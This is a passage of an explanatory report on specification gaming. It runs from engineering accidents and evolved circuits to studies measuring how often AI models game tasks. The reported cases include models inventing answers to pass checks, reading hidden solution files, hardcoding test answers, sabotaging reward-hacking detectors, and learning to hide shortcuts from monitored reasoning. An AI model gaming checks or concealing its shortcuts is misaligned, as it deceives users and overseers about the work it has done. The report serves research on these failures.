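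Even Three Mile Island, Perrow's central example, may not fit his theory. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that in 1977 a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators had cut back the emergency water, as happened at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. Given this history, the accident looks more like the result of poor handling of information than of an unforeseeable combination of failures.

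### Risks that recur in cloud services

Software engineers have reached a view close to Perrow's from their own experience. Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, lists the patterns that keep appearing in accounts of major incidents and calls them fundamentally unavoidable. Most incidents fall into three areas:

- **Saturation:** some resource reaches its limit. Hochstein worries most about databases, because an overloaded one is hard to diagnose and hard to restore.
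- **Networking:** requests do not reach a service that can answer them. They may disappear, or they may go to a service without the capacity to handle them.
- **Security:** a system meant to keep attackers out also keeps legitimate users out, for example because nobody renewed a certificate.

The rest of the list covers changes that a company has to make. Staff have less practice and poorer tools for uncommon changes, such as moving to a new system or stepping in by hand to fix a minor problem. Some changes also make a system more complicated, and Hochstein includes among these adding parts meant to improve reliability.

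The outages at Microsoft and AWS fit this list well. Servers ran out of resources in both, rerouting and DNS are both networking matters, and a reliability mechanism caused much of the damage in both. But the categories are so broad that nearly all outages would fit. For example, almost any system that stops under load has reached some limit. The list also gives no frequencies, so a company cannot use it to decide which risk to spend the most on.

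The Berkeley group's findings seem most useful when applied to Hochstein's more specific point about uncommon changes. Carrier crews land aircraft at sea every day, but Microsoft's engineers can rarely, if ever, have practised restarting most of the gateway while the world's email programs were trying to reconnect.

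## When does a search process exploit a gap in its specification?

In the accidents and outages described so far, circumstances such as a wet runway, a leap day, or a busy morning in North American offices exposed the gap in the specification. An optimiser finds gaps by trying many candidates and keeping whichever scores best. Exploiting a gap that ordinary use would rarely expose can then become the most likely result.

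Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 satisfies the score without doing what the designers wanted. If an optimiser tries n candidates at random, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of exploiting a gap in the specification, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5 per cent for 100 candidates and 99.995 per cent for 10,000. A designer who inspects ten candidates by hand has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the problem.

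If an unwanted candidate scores highest, the optimiser keeps it. An evolutionary search builds each generation from variants of the best candidates so far, so it also produces more candidates like the unwanted one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search pointless.

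If proper solutions are rare, an unwanted candidate may win even without the highest possible score. Suppose a proper solution scores just as well as an unwanted one, but only one candidate in 100,000 is proper. A search that tries 10,000 candidates has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding a proper solution, but will almost certainly find an unwanted one.

Real optimisers usually build on partial success rather than choosing at random. They can therefore reach an extremely rare candidate if a series of small improvements leads to it, and may never reach a more common one without such a series. The arithmetic shows why the number of tries matters, but not which gap a particular search will find.

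### Evolved circuits and a boat race

The oldest case here dates from 1996, long before large language models. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had to fit in a 10-by-10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock or outside components to time the signal. The search tested 50 circuits on the real chip for about five seconds each, bred the next 50 mainly from the better ones, and continued for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests over two to three weeks.

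The final circuit did the job perfectly with only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably acted through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, much like the unlisted connections in Driscoll's cases. The circuit worked perfectly only within the 10°C temperature range that occurred during the search. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

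Thompson wanted the search to use whatever physics the chip offered, so this was not a loophole. The search did clearly exploit the scoring formula, which rewarded a difference in average output voltage between the two tones. Because of small effects in the measuring equipment, a circuit that just copied its input to its output also showed a slight difference. The search got stuck on these useless circuits until Thompson added two constants that reduced their score to zero.

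*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, but random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise, and 10 of 20 runs produced working oscillators.

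Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals only had to stay steady for the two thousandths of a second in which the equipment sampled them. Other evolved circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that measured them, and some stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

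The reward for noise created the gap, but without it the search would probably have found nothing. Designers often face this choice, because a score that rewards only complete success gives a search little guidance.

An agent trained by OpenAI also exploited a score that rewarded partial success, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race, and trained the agent by reinforcement learning to maximise it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

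Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), describe the points as a *shaping reward*, which is given for steps towards a goal, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. A shaping reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent loses the reward it gained for progress if it undoes that progress. With a potential-based reward, the boat would have gained nothing by circling.

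*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 stories like these from the work of over 100 researchers. It is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a similar collection about evolutionary search. Its authors report that newer AI models have not removed the problem and can make it worse. But they chose the stories for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often a search exploits a gap in its specification.

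### Repairs that delete the feature

An automatic program repair system changes a faulty program in many ways until one version passes all the tests. The developers of GenProg, an evolutionary repair system, reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined its patches and those of two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

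| System | Patches examined | Really passed the tests | Correct | Passed and equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches appeared to pass only because the test scripts were too weak. For libtiff, an image library, nearly all the scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

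Of the 181 patches that passed, only 12 were correct, and 163 each amounted to a single change that removed part of what the program did. Typically, one test exposed a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. For one bug in libtiff, the patches removed a faulty overflow check instead of correcting it, which brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Such tests may be good enough for human programmers, who know they are supposed to keep the feature.

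The systems often produced several patches for the same bug, so the 181 cases are not independent. GenProg correctly repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. For comparison, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 bugs and passing ones for 27, at least as many as any of the other systems.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it produced none.

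Most of the correct repairs were outside GenProg's search. Another repair system could make correct fixes for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could make only 3 of those fixes. GenProg's score, the number of tests passed, also gave it little guidance, because usually only one test failed at the start and a partial repair didn't raise the score. A search like that is close to random. The opening arithmetic is a fair description of it because deletions were common among the candidates and correct repairs were rare or absent.

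### Compilers that remove safety checks

A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, exploits gaps by logic instead of trial and error. It looks for faster instructions that the rules of the language allow. The C standard leaves some cases undefined, such as reading memory through a null pointer (one that points to nothing), so the compiler may assume they never occur.

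Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, give an example from the Linux kernel:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;   /* read memory through tun */
if (!tun)                    /* is tun a null pointer? */
    return POLLERR;          /* if so, stop here */
```

The programmer put the null check on the pointer tun after the line that read through it. This would normally be a mild defect, because reading through a null pointer stops the process. But the language standard leaves that read undefined, so the compiler GCC could assume that tun was not null, and it removed the check as redundant. An attacker able to make address zero readable could get past that read, and no check remained to stop the attack.

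The standard allows the removal. Programmers have called such behaviour baffling, while compiler writers reply that the code was already wrong. Both have a point, because the code does break the rules, but few programmers know those rules well enough to notice. The gap is partly deliberate, since it lets compilers produce fast code without extra checks.

Wang and colleagues built a tool that simplifies a program twice, first without the assumption that undefined cases never occur and then with it. The tool reports any code that disappears only the second time. It found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. Wang and colleagues estimate that 40 per cent of 8,575 C and C++ packages in the Debian operating system contain code of this kind, though not every instance is a security hole.

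### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure, M, can stop tracking a goal, G, when someone optimises M.

The *regressional* form arises whenever the measure is inexact. If M = G + noise, the candidates with the highest M tend to have high noise as well as high G. Suppose G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A candidate with an M of 4 then has an expected G of only 2. This is fairly harmless, because a higher M still means a higher G on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses its players by height alone. The team would miss many of the best players, but would presumably still do better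 than by choosing at random.

Larger scoring errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the top candidates goes with a lower value of the goal. A simpler made-up case shows part of the reason. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 gets 100 undeserved points, more than any candidate could earn on merit. A search through 10,000 candidates will include about ten of these, and one of them will win. The search therefore gives no better result than a search through about ten candidates.

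In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. OpenAI's boat fits this form, because points and progress presumably went together while players raced normally. In the *causal* form, someone changes the measure without changing what it was measuring, as when a teacher alters test scores. GenProg's PHP patches came close to this when they broke the script that reported the results.

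The *adversarial* form involves other people or agents with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. GenProg had no goals of its own, so a search can go wrong without an adversary.

### When is a score safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible for a better score to mean a worse result. They compare a true reward, which expresses what people want, with a proxy, the reward that the optimiser uses. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that:

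J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

In other words, a change from π to π′ improves the score and makes the result worse.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

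The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, averages only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 on average to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If policies can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. If the list of policies is finite, there is nearly always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this part of the proof.) But the proof builds the proxy from the true reward, which designers usually cannot write down.

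*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea to an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its surroundings. In the reference model's terms, the false statement is then in the domain assumptions, W, rather than the specification, S. The result is worse, because even when the list of policies is finite, there may be no inaccurate model that is safe.

These theorems show only that hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It would count a dishwashing reward as hackable because a robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which no optimiser is likely to discover while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The definition also does not measure harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026)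 points out that a hackable reward may still produce a policy that works well.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to everyday use, by comparing the optimised policy with ordinary behaviour. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. A policy that optimises speed is reward hacking if it makes commutes worse than they are with typical human driving. This definition is a better guide to whether anyone is worse off, but designers need a sensible policy for comparison, which they may not have for a new task.

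### How gaming differs from ordinary failure

Specification gaming and ordinary failures often start from the same kinds of error, such as a missing requirement or a false assumption. GenProg's tests did not require a patch to keep the feature it repaired, and the rule for the park turnstile omitted when to lock the barrier. OpenAI's assumption that points would reflect progress was false, as was the assumption in the Warsaw case that an aircraft on the runway has enough weight on its wheels. Tests can miss the problem in both gaming and ordinary failures. CrowdStrike's automated tests did not exercise the comparison that later crashed computers, and GenProg's tests would typically still pass if a patch removed the faulty feature.

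CrowdStrike's program ran for five months before a new rule happened to expose the fault, but a search tries so many candidates that it can produce the trigger itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes how a model in training can exploit an ordinary defect in its *verifier*, the program that scores its answers. The model can do this without intending to cheat. The paper proposes testing verifiers with many altered inputs before training starts. In its review of earlier research, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap as a property of the proxy, one that widens as optimisation continues.

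Gaming also persists, because an optimiser selects exploits that score well repeatedly, whereas an ordinary fault may cause trouble only on a leap day or when an operator types fast. That should make gaming easier to notice, but only for someone who looks at the behaviour as well as the score. Three years after GenProg's results appeared, Qi and colleagues could find no earlier systematic check of whether its patches were correct.

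When developers close a gap that a search has found, the search returns the next-best candidate, which may depend on another gap. By contrast, correcting one ordinary fault does not usually make another more likely to cause harm. Fixing the race condition in the Therac-25, for example, would not have made its one-byte counter more dangerous.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. Two of four early runs scored as well as a model that discards nothing, because their programs lacked a few characters of code that should have shortened the list of items to keep. The evaluator did not check the list's length. The researchers added that check, but a later program got a false score by changing code that the search was supposed to leave alone.

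*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports similar problems from users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with language models. One user found that it had created a new type of list and redefined its length. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it was meant to hold everywhere.

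Sometimes one patch is enough. While using the tasks in *Gaia2* (2026) to train an AI agent, researchers found that it had learned to put complicated code into its answers, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong ones. They stopped this by adding a check on style. A patch probably lasts longer when the intended solution is within reach and becomes the easiest way to a high score, which was rarely the case for GenProg.

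The few missing characters in the memory programs would be an ordinary bug if a programmer had left them out by mistake. They became part of an exploit when the search kept the faulty programs because they scored well. One way to distinguish an exploit from a bug is to correct the scoring and run the search again. Behaviour that depended on the gap should disappear, as GenProg's deletions did, while a bug that never affected the score should be as likely as before.

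A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes this as pursuing unintended objectives "despite correct training feedback". Suppose OpenAI had rewarded its boat only for finishing, and every training course had ended beside a lighthouse. The agent might have learned to steer for lighthouses. It would do well in training, but on a course with the lighthouse somewhere else it would miss the finish and earn a low reward. More varied training courses would help with this problem. In the lagoon, the boat earned a high reward while it went in circles, so a better scoring rule would help there.

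Thompson's circuit is harder to classify. Its score measured the right task, but only on one part of one chip and over a narrow range of temperatures. An engineer could say that the score left out a requirement, or that the search never tested the circuit in the conditions where it would fail. Thompson proposed a remedy that addresses both problems, which is to test every candidate on about ten chips made in different batches and kept at different temperatures.

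## How often do current AI models game their tasks, and what drives it?

OpenAI's boat agent learned to stay in its lagoon during training, while a search was still adjusting it to earn more points. Most people use language models that have finished training, so no search is adjusting the model to score higher while it works on their request. Researchers have tested whether such models still game new tasks, and nearly all the models do in at least some tests. The measured rates range from zero to more than 90 per cent, depending on the model and even more on the test.

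### Empty files, wrong tests and missed quotas

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published in May 2026 by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner, presents eight settings that a model can game. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. The prompt explains that a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. The model games this setting if it makes up an answer that passes the check and does not mention the empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

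In two other settings, the model writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output. A correct program would fail that test, so passing every test counts as gaming. In a sales setting, it is the last day of the quarter and the model's valid sales fall short of its quota. It can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one a colleague made.

The models tested included Grok 4, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Each gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. Their makers have all released newer models since.

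### The effect of training by reward

The same study compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. This training teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its tasks more often than the first, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These increases are relative, so a rise of 170 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on other models' written reasoning. In the other three pairs, the rate rose by at least 56 per cent.

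On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. This difference would make sense if the models had learned to game tasks from programming problems in training. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models often could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models that share a design and initial training. V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement instead, took them in 13.9 per cent. Because the two models were trained separately after the initial stage, other differences in their later training may also have contributed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls the comparison "suggestive".

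*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it follows the same small models through training. The researchers trained them first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, in a setting designed for studying reward hacking. They measured gaming on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One model's gaming rate rose from 4 per cent before any of this training to 41 per cent after it. Another's was still 3 per cent after the examples and rose to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

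In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 as text. Some of these puzzles keep two scores, one that the model receives and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In the boat race puzzle, the model is meant to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Small models did badly on both scores before training. After training, the larger of them scored about 22 on the visible measure and close to zero on the hidden one, because they moved back and forth over a single arrow. They found this trick so early that they never tried a full lap. In a similar puzzle, prompts that encouraged exploration did not help.

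Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without training them. Their prompt didn't state the goal of completing laps, so a model that collected points instead wasn't really disobeying an instruction. When they told one version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The version of Qwen3 that reasons at length scored 48 without being told the goal.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how long six models could reason. All six gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting, so more reasoning does not always mean more gaming.

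### Harder tasks, more shortcuts

The difficulty of the honest solution has a more consistent effect on gaming. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent has to find certain records in a large log file, which properly takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a leftover index file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps. Thaman counted this as gaming, along with forging intermediate results and tampering with the checks. The shortcuts were not planted as bait, but copied a common practice in tests of AI agents, which often leave such files where the agent can open them.

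Thaman then made the tasks harder and left the shortcuts as they were. The typical honest solution now took 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models gamed more. The rate of gaming for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had taken no shortcuts in the standard tasks, rose to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, though each of these rises is too small to be reliable on its own.

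In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle. The loopholes included a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. A program recorded whenever a model used one, so nobody had to judge what the model was doing, although merely opening the hidden file counted as use. Across 12 models, the average rate of loophole use ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the three games where Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty, most models used the loopholes more as the games got harder.

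How often a model used one loophole was a poor predictor of how often it used another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 per cent of the runs where it could, but altered what its opponent was told in under 6 per cent. In a separate experiment with ten games in a row, a model that had used a loophole once almost always did so again.

Some models look for a shortcut even when there is none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) asked nine models to make 20 difficult repairs to large programs such as Linux. Human programmers had made these repairs long ago, but Gui removed the finished versions from the projects' histories, cut off network access, and counted the models' attempts to find them. Nearly every model searched for the finished repair on at least some tasks, typically after its own work had stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded search was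 on a task where looking through the installed software was probably part of the work.

Gui gives no overall rate and did not test OpenAI's GPT models. Gui's explanation is that the models learned to search during training, in environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but Gui had no access to the training. Some of the other searches may also have been ordinary work.

### Gaming or an ordinary bug?

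Gaming is harder to recognise when an agent writes a whole program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 such tasks, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that used several features together. In a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

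The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was larger for bigger programs, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the expected answers to the visible tests.

That compiler was plainly an exploit, but ordinary bugs may explain much of the gap. A human programmer given too large a task could also write features that work separately but fail together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of ability were part of the cause. The gap is a good measure of how far to trust a program that has passed its tests, but not of how often an agent exploited the tests instead of trying to do the job.

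### Why the rates cannot be compared

The widest test of recent models, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), gave nine agents ten kinds of task, most of which contained a clue to a forbidden answer. In one, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but data stored with the image point to a file of coordinates. The agent may notice the clue, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The overall cheating rates were 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, about 47 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than three newer models and made less use of those they found.

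The difference between these figures and Thaman's does not show that gaming has increased fivefold, because the studies measure different things. Thaman's figures are shares of separate steps or chains of steps, while Phan and colleagues average ten categories, one of which measures flattery on a different scale. Roth and colleagues count runs of three games. If a model used a loophole in 7 per cent of games, independently each time, it would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of such runs (1 − 0.93³). Gui counts failed attempts, and the figure in *SpecBench* is a difference between two scores.

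Small changes to a single test can matter as much. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, in which agents could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt said that the test measured their ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent could do on its own. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to mention "other players", GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30 per cent to zero.

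The *harness*, the program that runs a model and gives it tools, can also change the ranking. When six models each ran in their own maker's harness, Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest average rate, 41.6 per cent. In a general-purpose harness it had the highest, 96.6 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore advises against pooling such rates. It recommends that each report state what counts as one case, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and how the researchers identified an exploit. It also recommends that researchers check whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole.

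### Instructions and locked files

Telling a model not to game a task usually helps, but how much varies widely. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4 to 2.8 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9 to 58.9 per cent. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven agents gamed 57.1 per cent of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid.

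When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit and told models not to use it, gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell less in the programming ones. Real users could rarely give such precise instructions, because they would have to foresee the exploit. With the empty file, telling models to skip any task that could not be done brought the rate below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which still invented an answer 7 per cent of the time.

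Thaman reduced the agents' opportunities to game their tasks by restricting access to files, protecting the checks and verifying each step, and the average rate of gaming fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The agents still completed almost as many tasks (82.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 before), so they had rarely needed the shortcuts to succeed. This result covers only the exploits that Thaman's rules could detect, and a more capable model might find others.

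### From shortcuts to sabotage

Gaming tasks in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a model texts about ways to game programming tests. They then trained it by reward on real programming tasks they knew could be gamed in those ways. The model learned to use the tricks, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning that it had others. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

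How far the gaming spread to other misconduct depended on how the researchers presented the tricks in training. When they told the model in the prompt that gaming the tests was acceptable in this case, it still gamed them, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that a model normally learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission weakens the link. The experiment shows that gaming can spread into sabotage, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work.

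### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is gaming a task. This catches many exploits. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning openly explained 72 per cent of theirs. The method works less well if training teaches a model to leave the explanation out.

Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google found a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google did not use the run for any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with gaming became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of gaming in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned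 rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. The number it did mention fell only from 89 to about 80. These figures are rough, because the percentages may not all cover the same solutions. But anyone who tracked only those words would have thought that gaming had more than halved. The indicator light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way.

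The misplaced penalty was an ordinary engineering fault. In most programs, such a fault would only have lowered some scores. Here, training was optimising the model for higher scores, and the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, which was apparently easier than not taking it. This is specification gaming, with the faulty penalty as part of the specification. Correcting the fault would not by itself undo what the model had learned. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

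### Are the tests too contrived?

A sceptic could reply that many of these tests leave a model almost no option but to cheat. In several *CheatBench* tasks, honest work could not pass the check. In one, agents had to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checker accepted only an unrelated number that Phan and colleagues had planted, so a correct count would have been rejected every time. Such a task shows how a model behaves after repeated rejection, and models may cheat far less often in normal work. The chess result also supports the sceptic, since most of the gaming disappeared once the prompt no longer asked for the impossible.

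This objection is weaker against Thaman's tests, which had honest solutions and no planted bait, and against Gui's, where models searched for answers that were not there. In *CheatBench*, models cheated in 74.6 per cent of the episodes in which they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, but also in 62.3 per cent of the others, so they do not seem to have been only playing along with an obvious test. The tests may also miss some gaming, because most detect only exploits that the researchers thought of.

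Evidence from outside such tests consists mostly of incidents. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They also report that agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor. Both incidents happened during training or evaluation, not during use by customers.

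Flattery is the clearest case from everyday use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model agreed with users too readily and praised them too much. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed to the problem. Users gave higher ratings to answers that pleased them, even when other answers would have served them better.

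Nobody seems to have published how often AI models game their tasks in everyday use. The rate would be hard to measure, because a customer whose new program passes all its tests has no second, hidden set of tests to run.

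## How do engineers classify failures, and do the classifications agree?

Researchers have to agree on which events are gaming and which are ordinary bugs before they can count how often AI models game their tasks. With other failures too, investigators use categories to narrow down the cause, managers to choose a remedy, and statisticians to count. One scheme rarely suits all of them. "Wrong output" may be a good category for counting complaints, but it doesn't help a programmer find the fault.

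### Eight questions about a fault

Avižienis and colleagues, whose definitions of fault, error and failure many engineers use, also classify faults from eight viewpoints. Each amounts to a question with two possible answers:

- Did the fault arise during development or during use?
- Is it inside the system or outside it?
- Did nature or a person cause it?
- Does it affect hardware or software?
- Did the person mean to do harm?
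- Did the person act deliberately or by mistake?
- Was it an accident or a result of incompetence?
- Is it permanent or temporary?

Eight such questions allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but Avižienis and colleagues consider only 31 likely. Many of the rest make no sense. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray cannot be malicious or due to incompetence. Some odd combinations are possible, though. An attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that defeat its security creates an external, malicious hardware fault.

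Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. An engineer can usually tell whether a fault is in hardware or software, but Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether someone was incompetent. They also apply the idea of incompetence to whole organisations, citing a failed replacement for the US air traffic control system that wasted $1.5 billion.

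The 31 classes form three larger groups: development faults, physical faults, and interaction faults, which come from outside the system during use. The groups overlap. A manufacturing defect in a chip is both a development fault and a physical fault, so adding up the groups counts it twice.

Engineers classify failures separately from faults because one fault can produce several kinds of failure. Cloudflare's overlong list, for example, stopped its newer software but made its older software give wrong scores. Engineers classify a failure by whether the content or the timing of the service was wrong, whether the system gave a warning, whether all users saw the same thing, and how serious the consequences were.

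### Random and systematic failures

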